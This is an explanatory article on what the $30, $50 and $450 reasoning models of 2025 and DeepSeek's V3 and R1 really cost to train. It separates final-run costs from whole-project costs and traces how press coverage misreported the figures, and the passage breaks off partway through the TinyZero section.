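# What the $30, $50 and $450 reasoning models of 2025 really cost

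## What a training-cost figure counts

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working step by step, in a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, a model that anyone could download and that the company said was on a par with o1. In the same months several small teams reported that they had reproduced some of this ability at very low cost: $450 for Sky-T1, $50 for s1 and $30 for TinyZero. Each of these is a headline figure, the dollar amount attached to a model in its title, announcement or press coverage. The figures were mostly correct for what they counted. To understand what they counted, it helps to know how developers build such a model and where the money goes.

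### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. The developer trains the model on a vast body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue any text and has learned a great deal of mathematics and code, but has not yet been trained to answer questions, let alone to work through one for thousands of words. For cost purposes, a project's base model is whatever pretrained model it starts from. Some projects start from a model that another company has already tuned to follow instructions, or even to reason, so they get more of the work for free.

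Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. In one form of it, supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model questions with good answers and adjusts it to reproduce those answers token by token. According to the company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek assembled about 805,000 such examples for R1, averaging about 5,400 tokens each. That makes 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03 per cent of V3's pretraining total, so even two or three passes over the data cost very little, and any real expense is in getting the examples.

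Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems and a checker, but no worked answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result (by comparing a number with the known answer, say, or by running code against test cases), and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek used a variant named group relative policy optimization. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and each answer earns a reward. The weight that training then gives an answer is its advantage:

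advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the model more likely to produce answers like the four right ones. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The starting model therefore matters a great deal. Epoch AI, a research group that studies the computing behind AI, said in January 2025 that reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base model, because a strong one gets rewards often enough at the start to learn from them.

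DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying this method alone to V3's base model. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But R1-Zero's working was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand tidied traces, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the 805,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

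Distillation is training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. It is often supervised fine-tuning with the teacher's reasoning traces as the worked examples. DeepSeek used it to turn several small models into reasoners, and once R1 was public, anyone else could do the same. Epoch AI took DeepSeek's results as evidence that a limited amount of fine-tuning on traces is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner, and suggested that this is why a company like OpenAI might want to keep its traces secret. Distillation also complicates cost accounting because the teacher's developer has already paid for the hard part of the work.

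### The lines of a full account

The usual unit of price is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor used for one hour. The basic formula is short:

cost = number of GPUs × hours × rental price per GPU-hour

Eight GPUs running for ten hours at $2 an hour cost $160. That prices one run. A full account of a reasoning model would have more lines:

- **Base model.** The pretraining run, and the work of collecting and filtering the text.
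- **Teacher traces.** The fee for running the teacher or, on a stricter view, some share of what the teacher cost to build.
- **Final run.** The GPU-hours of the one training run that produced the released model.
- **Other runs.** Trials on smaller models, tests of settings, failures and restarts.
- **Evaluation.** Benchmark runs, which are not trivial for models that write long answers. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to every question on the mathematics examination to get a stable score.
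- **Staff.** Researchers and engineers, and the people who write or check training examples.
- **Hardware.** The machines, their housing and their electricity, if the developer owns them.

The hourly price of renting a machine already includes a share of its purchase price and power, plus the owner's margin. A training-cost figure can therefore include either the rent or the purchase price, but including both counts the same chips twice.

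The cost of the teacher model depends heavily on whether it includes training the teacher or only buying its output. Epoch AI gave R1's launch price as $2.20 per million output tokens. At that price an outsider could buy a thousand traces of 5,400 tokens each for about $12, though R1 itself cost millions of dollars to train.

These lines give three totals. Final-run cost is only the rental price of the GPU-hours in the final run. It suits someone who already has the base model, data, code and right settings and wants to repeat the run. Whole-project cost is everything spent to reach the model, including the other runs, data, evaluation and staff. It suits a laboratory or ministry budgeting for the same result without a recipe to follow. Replacement cost of the base is what it would cost to pretrain the starting model again if nobody could download it free. A team that spends $50 on its final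 run and starts from a free model that would cost millions of dollars to replace has achieved something real, but its result depended on someone else releasing that model.

### V3 and the $5.576 million

DeepSeek's figures became the standard comparison for every cheap model that followed, and they are detailed enough to work through line by line. The table gives the counts DeepSeek published for V3 in December 2024 and for R1 nine months later. All the hours are on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules, which DeepSeek assumed would rent for $2 an hour.

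| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 in all** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
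| **Added for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training on each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. For V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 2.664 million GPU-hours, which matches the figure in the first row.

Directly after giving the $5.576 million total, DeepSeek wrote that the figure covered only the official training of V3, meaning the final run, and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation is a trial run that removes or changes one component to see what it contributed.) *How DeepSeek Did It* lists other items that critics found missing: salaries, data purchase and annotation, and failed runs. The rent is also notional, since Data Center Dynamics noted that DeepSeek did not rent the servers.

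There is a smaller gap in the post-training row. DeepSeek taught the finished V3 to reason partly by distillation from an early model of the R1 series. The $10,000 pays for the student's GPU-hours, and the teacher's appear nowhere in V3's table. (R1 grew from V3's base model, which had not yet gone through this step, so the two models did not teach each other in a circle.)

The first readers took the total at face value, which was fair for comparing one training run with another. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a blog entry from the week of the release, Willison concluded that a frontier-class model by 2024 standards now took less than $6 million to train. The entry also compares V3's GPU-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times as many.

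### Whether the figure was believable

A month later R1 came out, technology shares fell, and the $5.576 million figure became controversial. Fortune (2025) reported that several experts thought DeepSeek's claims were misleading or plainly untrue. One of them, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could not admit it because of export controls.

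Epoch AI checked the claim with arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or a little over 3 × 10²⁴. An H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. The reported GPU-hours therefore imply that the chips did useful arithmetic at about 23 per cent of their peak rate. That rate is ordinary, and Epoch was more puzzled that the run had been so expensive. Anyone can check the parameter counts because the model is public, but the token count is DeepSeek's own figure, which Epoch found in line with other models of that size.

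Other papers give similar GPU-hour totals. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to V3's dimensions and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its dollar prediction, $2.9 million, was much lower than DeepSeek's figure because the formulas assumed about $1.16 per GPU-hour. At that price, DeepSeek's hours would have cost $3.2 million, which shows how much such figures depend on the assumed rental price. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss at 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, so totals of this size are evidently not unique to DeepSeek.

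The best-known attack on the $6 million figure is *DeepSeek Debates*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. They said the figure was wrong, and compared it to taking one item on a bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came out of, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation GPUs. About 10,000 of these were H100s and 10,000 were H800s, with many more of the weaker H20 on order. They put spending on GPUs at well over $500 million, the capital cost of all the servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

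The SemiAnalysis estimate is compatible with Epoch's argument, because it covers what a company must own and spend before it can attempt the pretraining run, while Epoch's argument concerns whether 2,048 GPUs could complete that run in under two months. Patel and colleagues describe the $6 million as the GPU cost of the run and offer no other number for it. They object to people treating that figure as the cost of developing the model. Multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving design that makes V3 cheap to run, took a team several months to develop, and the table doesn't include the salaries or GPU time for that work.

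By their numbers, V3's cluster of 2,048 GPUs is about 4 per cent of a fleet of 50,000. Spread evenly across the fleet, $1.6 billion comes to some $32,000 per GPU. At that price, buying the cluster outright would have cost around $65 million, nearly twelve times the rent for the run. This estimate is rough, since the fleet mixes chips of different prices. But it explains how a company can truthfully report a $5.6 million run even though $5.6 million would be far too little to match the company.

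The $1.6 billion covers machines that High-Flyer also used for trading, that served DeepSeek's users, and that will train later models. So it isn't the cost of V3 or R1 either, though critics have sometimes used it that way. V3's whole-project cost lies somewhere between the two figures, and DeepSeek has never published it. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. In November 2026, after DeepSeek had moved on to its V4 series, Huxiu's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026) described Silicon Valley podcasts still calling the $6 million a misreading and putting the true sum at perhaps hundreds of millions.

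Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more useful comparison. In an essay that Willison excerpted, he put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars and described V3 as an expected point on a curve of falling costs. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and so has an interest in saying this, but he does compare one training cost with another. By that measure, V3 was several times cheaper than a good American model from some months earlier, far short of a thousand times cheaper.

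For R1 and anything else built on V3, the same $5.576 million is also a first estimate of what replacing the base model would cost, though a low one. DeepSeek released V3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but not the text it learned from or the full training code. A guest in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* said that without the data, replicating the model would cost far more than the GPU-hours suggest. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* similarly warned against using the last run's $5 million to estimate what frontier models cost.

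### R1 and the $294,000

When R1 appeared in January 2025, its paper gave no training cost. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek left the figure out deliberately, because R1 must have taken so much computing that publishing it would have revealed more hardware than the company admitted to having. Epoch AI estimated that training R1 cost about $1 million on top of the cost of V3.

The answer came on 17 September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, referred readers to the supplementary material for the cost, and the table there came to $294,000. The sum is easy to check. R1-Zero ran on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, R1 on the same 512 for about 80, and the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours:

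- 512 × 198 = 101,376
- 512 × 80 = 40,960
- 101,376 + 40,960 + 5,000 = 147,336 GPU-hours
- 147,336 × $2 = $294,672

DeepSeek rounded to the nearest thousand GPU-hours, which gives $294,000. Some reports give 648 GPUs instead of 512. The supplement writes the number as "64*8", which becomes 648 if the asterisk is lost in copying. But 648 doesn't fit the reported cost, because the same running time on that many GPUs would cost about $370,000.

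This too is a final-run cost, though a broad one that includes R1-Zero and the making of the data as well as the last stretch of training. It leaves out work that DeepSeek mentions in the same passage. The team first tried the method on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, using A100 chips, and scaled up only when the results looked promising. DeepSeek gives no price for those trials, or for the human annotators who rewrote R1-Zero's traces in a more natural style and then checked a model's imitations of their rewrites. Estimating how large such costs usually are requires figures from laboratories that have measured them.

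Epoch AI's estimate was about three and a half times too high, which is respectable for a guess made without the key settings, and its author had said that it could be wrong in either direction. Epoch assumed, from DeepSeek's earlier work, that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or 65,536 answers, over 8,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, over 10,400 steps. R1-Zero therefore learned from roughly 5 million answers, where Epoch had assumed more than 500 million. This first phase cost a fifth of Epoch's $1 million estimate, although the difference in the number of answers implied a hundredth.

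Each answer therefore cost about twenty times what Epoch had estimated. Part of the gap may be due to length, since Epoch assumed an average of 4,000 tokens and DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536. The rest must be due to idle hardware. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the GPUs ran at about 1 per cent of their peak rate, and if they averaged 12,000, the rate was still only a few per cent. Rates can fall this low in reinforcement learning because the GPUs spend much of their time generating text one token at a time, and a batch is not complete until its longest answer is. DeepSeek describes several measures to shorten that wait. Epoch had dismissed rates as low as 5 per cent as unrealistic. A count of the arithmetic is therefore a poor guide to the cost of this kind of training, and the GPU-hours have to come from whoever ran the machines.

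The $294,000 is still DeepSeek's own count, but its size is at least plausible. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, ran the reinforcement learning for its M1 model on 512 H800s for three weeks. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the cost at $0.53 million, a little under twice R1's figure. The suspicion that R1's computing was too large to publish looks weak, since 512 GPUs is a quarter of the cluster that DeepSeek had already disclosed for V3.

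### How the part became the whole

Making R1 from scratch cost $5.86 million, counting only the official runs. This includes $5.566 million from the V3 total for R1's base model, which is V3 before post-training. R1's own training cost the other $294,000, or 5 per cent.

Much of the press reported the $294,000, about 5 per cent of the total, as the price of the whole model. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* opened by saying that training took $294,000 and 512 chips. heise online's *Deepseek-R1* described the costs as again significantly lower than previous estimates, as though the new figure replaced the old one instead of adding to it. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* wrote that training had cost $294,000 "all told", then said in the next sentence that about $6 million more had gone on the base model. *Secrets of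 DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American's version of Nature's own news story, has the same inconsistency. The line under its headline says the firm made the model for $300,000, while the text correctly adds the $6 million. The Decoder was among the outlets that stated plainly that the figure excluded the base model.

Earlier coverage had made the opposite mistake. In the weeks after R1's release, the NZ Herald and others reported that R1 had cost $5.6 million, but that figure was for V3, and R1's cost was still unknown. A reader who followed the story through the year could reasonably have concluded that DeepSeek had cut its estimate for one model by 95 per cent.

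The September Reuters report, carried by CTV News, never mentions what V3 cost. It says R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to $82,000, not the $294,000 in its first sentence, because it omits the 198 hours for R1-Zero. It then compares the $294,000 with a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. Altman was talking about building a model from the ground up, so the comparable DeepSeek figure is V3's $5.576 million. Altman's $100 million is 18 times that figure and 340 times the $294,000.

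## Sky-T1 and the $450 figure

On 10 January 2025, ten days before DeepSeek announced R1, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released a reasoning model called Sky-T1-32B-Preview. The team called itself NovaSky, and the announcement, NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, had the subtitle "Train your own O1 preview model within $450". (O1-preview was an early version of o1.) The basis for the price is in the post itself. The training run took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100s, and the team priced those hours at the rates of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs:

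- 8 × 19 = 152 GPU-hours
- $450 ÷ 152 = $2.96 per GPU-hour

WHTop's *Lambda.ai On-demand 8x NVIDIA H100 SXM* (2025), a third-party listing from later that year, gives Lambda's on-demand rate as $2.99 an hour, which would make the run $454. The figure is therefore right to within rounding. It is also fairly cautious, because the team used a price that a newcomer with no contract would face. Lambda's October 2024 price page, *Train & fine-tune models on a GPU cloud built for AI workloads*, lists $1.89 an hour for customers who reserved at least 64 H100s for three years. At that rate, the run would have cost $287.

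So the $450 covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 is broader because it includes the computing used to produce the fine-tuning data.

### The recipe

NovaSky made Sky-T1 by distillation. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model whose weights Alibaba's Qwen team had already made public. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, also from Qwen, that NovaSky described as having no reasoning capabilities.

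The team began with problems that came with answers or tests. The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection that includes contest and olympiad questions, and the programming problems came from two datasets, APPS and TACO. QwQ wrote a solution to each problem, showing its working.

The Sky-T1 team then used rejection sampling, generating solutions and discarding those that failed a check. Math solutions had to match the known answer exactly, and code had to pass the tests supplied with the problem. Discarded solutions were wasted, whereas in reinforcement learning a wrong attempt still affects the model. The checks covered only the result, so a trace with faulty reasoning could pass if its answer happened to be right.

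The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to rewrite QwQ's traces in a uniform layout. QwQ sometimes put its code in the middle of an answer, while the team's software looked for it in the last block. QwQ had already solved most of the APPS problems, but only about 25 per cent of its solutions passed before the rewriting, compared with more than 90 per cent after it. The jump also implies that, for code at least, the team rewrote the traces before the final check, and so paid to rewrite some that it then threw away.

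About 10,000 mathematics examples and 5,000 coding examples remained, plus 1,000 science problems and puzzles from an earlier open project, STILL-2. The team gave the total as 17,000. It then fine-tuned the student on them in three passes, in batches of 96. That makes roughly 530 updates to the model's weights, at a little over two minutes each, and a cost of less than one cent per example per pass.

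### What the model scored

The table gives the percentage scores from the announcement. Math500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024 is the high-school contest on which DeepSeek tested R1-Zero. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (student before training) | Sky-T1 | o1-preview | QwQ (teacher) |
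|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 85.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.5 | 56.8 | 75.2 | 52.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 84.6 | 86.3 | 92.9 | 90.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 40.8 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 9.8 | 17.9 | 16.3 | 17.1 |

NovaSky wrote that Sky-T1 performed on par with o1-preview on popular reasoning and coding benchmarks. The table supports that for mathematics and the harder coding problems, though by thin margins. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, Sky-T1 answered 13 correctly and o1-preview 12. On Math500, Sky-T1 leads by one point in the announcement and by five in the later table on the project's code page, NovaSky's *SkyThought* (2025). The untrained student's score rose by about as much as Sky-T1's between the two tables.

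Sky-T1 compared less well with o1-preview in science, finishing 18 points behind it on GPQA-Diamond. Training closed only 11 points of the initial 30-point gap. The teacher scored just 52.5 on this test, and few of the training examples were about science, so the student could have learned little more from the data.

Sky-T1 scored close to its teacher, QwQ, on all six tests and beat it on three. But QwQ was already free to download, so anyone who wanted a model near o1-preview's level in mathematics and code could have had one in January 2025 without training anything. QwQ's developers had published the weights but not the data or the training code, so Sky-T1's main contribution was a recipe that other people could run.

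Sky-T1 kept some skills that its teacher, QwQ, was weaker at. According to NovaSky's code page, Sky-T1 scored 75.8 on a test of following precise instructions and 53.2 on a test of calling software tools, compared with 42.5 and 17.4 for QwQ. Before this training, the student model had scored slightly higher on both. For everyday use, these results may be a better argument for Sky-T1 than its one-question lead on AIME.

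Training also made the model much more expensive to run because its answers became longer. NovaSky (2025) reported that the average answer grew from 600 tokens to 3,503 on GPQA-Diamond, and from 618 to 14,564 on the hard coding problems. Two weeks after the release, the team published an updated model that wrote less. In *Think Less, Achieve More*, Griggs, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that its answers were up to 57 per cent shorter on challenging questions and that the additional training cost $275, again on eight H100s at Lambda's prices.

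### What the $450 left out

The announcement gives no prices for the team's other work, but describes enough of it to show where more money went. Before the final run, QwQ used GPU time to write every solution, including the ones the team rejected. OpenAI charged for GPT-4o-mini's rewriting. The student model was free only because Alibaba had paid to pretrain and tune it.

NovaSky also did earlier training runs on students with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, which improved only modestly. One 14-billion-parameter model, trained on APPS, went from 42.6 to 46.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The team read the smaller models' output and found that it was often repetitive.

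The team's first attempt with a 32-billion-parameter model used only 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems and raised the AIME score from 16.7 to 43.3 per cent. The team then added coding examples from APPS, and the score fell to 36.7. It thought the two subjects might need different kinds of reasoning, since working through code often involves simulating test inputs, while mathematical working is more direct. After it added harder mathematics and more complex coding problems from TACO, the score returned to 43.3. The explanation may be right, but the earlier fall was only two questions out of 30, which could easily be chance.

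That makes at least three runs at full size, and the $450 figure covers only the last. The first used about a fifth of the final number of examples and produced the same AIME score as the released model. It cost about $90 if the examples were of similar length and the model made as many passes over them. The earlier runs that the team described therefore probably cost hundreds of dollars, excluding the cost of testing the models and paying the staff.

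The team also probably didn't pay $450 for the final run. NovaSky thanked Lambda and Anyscale, another computing company, for "amazing compute support", and later added Databricks on the code page. Like DeepSeek's $2 an hour, the figure is an estimate of the market price of the computing time. That is the right way to price donated hardware for readers who will have to rent their own.

### The price of a teacher's traces

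The traces are the easiest of the missing items to price, because another team soon made a set of the same size. Within days of R1's release, Bespoke Labs, a company that makes tools for producing training data, repeated the Sky-T1 recipe with R1 as the teacher. *Bespoke-Stratos* reports that R1's traces were tidy enough to need no rewriting, and that the company used GPT-4o-mini instead of NovaSky's parsing software to judge the mathematics answers. Generating the data took an hour and a half.

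The traces reportedly cost $800. That figure comes from a secondary source, BestHub's *How Open‑Source Projects Reproduced DeepSeek‑R1 and Pushed LLM Limits*. The company's announcement gives the time but no price. Featherless' *Bespoke Stratos 32B*, a page from a company that hosts the model, reports that the training run took 27 hours on eight H100s. That is 216 GPU-hours, or about $640 at the rate behind Sky-T1's figure. If both reports are right, the traces cost about a quarter more than the training, and the total was about $1,440. A headline figure calculated in the same way as Sky-T1's would have included only the $640 for training.

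The $800 is higher than the list price of R1's output would suggest. The finished set held 16,700 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, so each one cost about 4.8 cents. At R1's launch price, a trace of the average length in DeepSeek's own fine-tuning data would cost 1.2 cents. Rejection accounts for part of the gap, since the buyer pays for every attempt:

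cost per usable trace = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts kept

Bespoke Labs kept only 25 per cent of the mathematics solutions when it used NovaSky's parser, which often rejected correct solutions because it couldn't find the answer in the text. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Bespoke kept 73 per cent, which reduced the number of attempts per usable trace from 4 to about 1.4. The rest of the gap may come from longer traces or a more expensive host. NovaSky may also have lost correct solutions to the parser, although its rewriting step would have made the answers easier to find.

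NovaSky's own traces probably cost less than $800, because QwQ is far smaller than R1 and needs much less hardware. Even at $400, they would have raised the cost of Sky-T1 from $450 to $850.

The more expensive teacher also produced a better student. Bespoke-Stratos-32B started from the same Qwen model as Sky-T1 and trained on about as many examples, yet it scored 63.3 per cent on AIME 2024, answering 19 questions correctly to Sky-T1's 13. It scored 75.2 against 56.8 on the medium LiveCodeBench problems, but gained barely a point on GPQA-Diamond. The recipe even worked on a 7-billion-parameter student, whose AIME score doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size reached 43.3 per cent in Bespoke's tests, but it had trained on 800,000 examples, which would cost about $38,000 at 4.8 cents each.

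A later paper, *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports both costs for a small model that grades other models' answers, trained with and without a teacher. The version with a teacher cost about $210 in GPU time and $130 in fees for 10,000 samples from Google's Gemini 2.5. The version without one cost about $690, all of it GPU time. Distillation thus halved the total cost, but would have seemed to cut it by more than two-thirds if the teacher's fees had been left out.

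Reasoning traces are expensive mainly because they are long. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and then off, and trained student models of five sizes on each set of answers. The traces were 5 to 20 times longer than the ordinary answers. Longer traces cost more to generate, because the teacher's output is priced by the token, and more to train on, because training time grows with the number of tokens. By that ratio, fine-tuning Sky-T1 on 17,000 ordinary answers would have cost between $22 and $90.

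Boizard and colleagues also found that the students' wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as their right ones. If the same is true of teachers, a rejected trace typically costs more to generate than one a team keeps. At Bespoke's rejection rate of 27 per cent, rejected traces would account for more than a third of the tokens.

With the same computing budget for training, a larger student taught with ordinary answers usually matched or beat a smaller one taught with traces. The exceptions were students of 7 billion parameters or more answering open-ended questions. Sky-T1's mathematics and coding problems are open-ended, though the model, at 32 billion parameters, is larger than any the study tested. The study also found that training on ordinary answers and then on traces captured most of the benefit, even when traces made up only 25 per cent of the data. Shortening the traces is another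 option. In *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), students trained on compressed traces kept up to 96 per cent of the accuracy.

Researchers still leave the teacher's work out of training costs. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (October 2026) does too, and states that its training-cost ratios are not ratios of total cost. It also gives a simple rule for sharing the expense, in which each training run's share is C ÷ N, where C is the cost of generating the traces and N is the number of runs that use them.

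### The title and the coverage

That rule is the best defence of NovaSky's title. The team published its 17,000 examples along with the code, the training log and the finished weights. Anyone who downloads the examples doesn't need to buy traces and can repeat the run for about $450, so for them "train your own" is close to literally true. Few of the companies whose models Sky-T1 challenged had disclosed anything comparable, and almost all the details that let outsiders criticise the figure come from the team.

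The words "O1 preview model" are harder to defend. The run produces a Qwen model that imitates QwQ and matches o1-preview on some tests but is far behind it in science. The cost of the run doesn't indicate what OpenAI's model cost to develop. An alternative title on the model's information page, NovaSky's *Sky T1 32B Preview* (2025), included the phrase "o1-preview performance in $450 budget", and "budget" suggests the cost of a whole project more than a single run.

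The claim spread quickly. The code page, which carried the $450 title, had 1,830 stars (programmers' bookmarks for projects they like) by 18 January, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Sky-T1* (2025). Some of the coverage kept to the team's wording. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) correctly gave $450 as the training cost, but it said that the model outshone o1, when the comparison was with o1-preview. Smol AI, a newsletter, wrote of a model fine-tuned "using 17k reasoning traces for just $450", which reads as though the price included the traces. In February, Mashable's *Researchers created an AI reasoning model on par with OpenAI's o1* said that Sky-T1 "cost $450".

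Reports differed in how they treated the gap in science. The newsletter item *Training a reasoning model for less than $450* cited Sky-T1's 56.8 per cent on GPQA-Diamond as evidence that it was competitive with o1-preview, which had scored 75.2. But TechCrunch's report, as summarised in News Minimalist's *UC Berkeley researchers release affordable open-source reasoning AI model Sky-T1*, noted that the model fell short on advanced science questions. Longport, an investors' news feed, made the plainest error about money when it gave $450 as the model's "development cost". The team's own post had already shown that development cost more than that, since it described abandoned small models and earlier runs at full size.

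## TinyZero and the $30 figure

TinyZero learned only from its own attempts at a number puzzle, whereas Sky-T1 learned by imitating another model's worked solutions. A Berkeley group led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student, had TinyZero's code online by 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1. The group was copying the method behind R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote on the *TinyZero* code page that you can "experience the Ahah moment yourself for < $30". The "aha moment" is the point in training when a model starts to check its own work and look for a better answer.

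In a CNBC story carried by NBC Miami, Jockims (2025) quotes Pan as saying that even DeepSeek's reported $6 million was "too expensive for us". The group therefore kept the project small, guessing that a smaller model with an easier task would still show the same behaviour.

### A puzzle with an automatic check

The task was Countdown, named after the British television show with a numbers round. The player gets a few numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give an example with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32:

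- 30 − 25 = 5
- 5 + 3 = 8
- 8 × 4 = 32

The model's answer would be (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, which equals 32. In TinyZero's version of the game, an answer must use every number exactly once, so 25 + 3 + 4 fails because it leaves out the 30, even though it also equals 32.

Countdown suits a cheap experiment because it takes hardly any mathematical knowledge, and a player who goes wrong can try something else. It also has few possible answers. Four numbers can go in 24 orders, with 5 ways to place the brackets and 64 choices of three operations, which makes 7,680 expressions, many of them equivalent. An ordinary program could try them all in a moment, but the point of the experiment was to see whether a language model would learn to search on its own.

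The group started from Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters that Alibaba had released for free. A program generated random puzzles, and the model wrote out its working and an answer without having been shown any solved puzzles. Another program checked that the answer used the right numbers and reached the target. When Gandhi and colleagues later trained models with TinyZero's code, they gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with 0.1 for putting the answer in the requested format.

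Their training algorithm was proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Where DeepSeek's method compares each answer with the average of its group, PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. In simplified form the calculation is:

advantage = reward − the critic's prediction

If the critic predicts 0.3 for a puzzle, a correct attempt has an advantage of +0.7 and a wrong one −0.3.

### Rebuilding the $30

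The code page gives neither an hourly rate nor a running time. The CNBC story describes the $30 as the price of renting two Nvidia H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, on a public cloud. Human Progress, a website run by the Cato Institute, reported that the two chips ran for under five hours "at just $6.40 per hour". That rate is second-hand, because Human Progress credited its account of the project to Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator.

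Its wording also leaves open whether $6.40 was the price of one GPU or of both. Over a full five hours, the two readings give:

- $6.40 for the pair: 5 × $6.40 = $32
- $6.40 for each GPU: 2 × 5 × $6.40 = $64

The rate of $6.40 an hour almost certainly covers both chips. In that case, the run would cost less than $30 if it finished within 4 hours and 41 minutes, which fits "under five hours". If the rate were for each chip, the run would have had to finish within 2 hours and 20 minutes, which is unlikely to be described as "under five hours".

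The pair reading also gives a plausible price of $3.20 per GPU-hour, slightly more than the $2.99 Lambda charged for an H100 that year. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small model cheaply, prices an H200 at $4.00 an hour. At that rate the run would cost at most $40, so the $30 figure is reasonable as the cost of the final run, though the exact rate is uncertain.

The run therefore took fewer than 10 GPU-hours, about a ten-thousandth of the 101,000 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The settings that Gandhi and colleagues used with the same code help to explain the difference. Their models tried 256 puzzles at each step, with four attempts at each puzzle, for 250 steps:

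256 × 4 × 250 = 256,000 attempts

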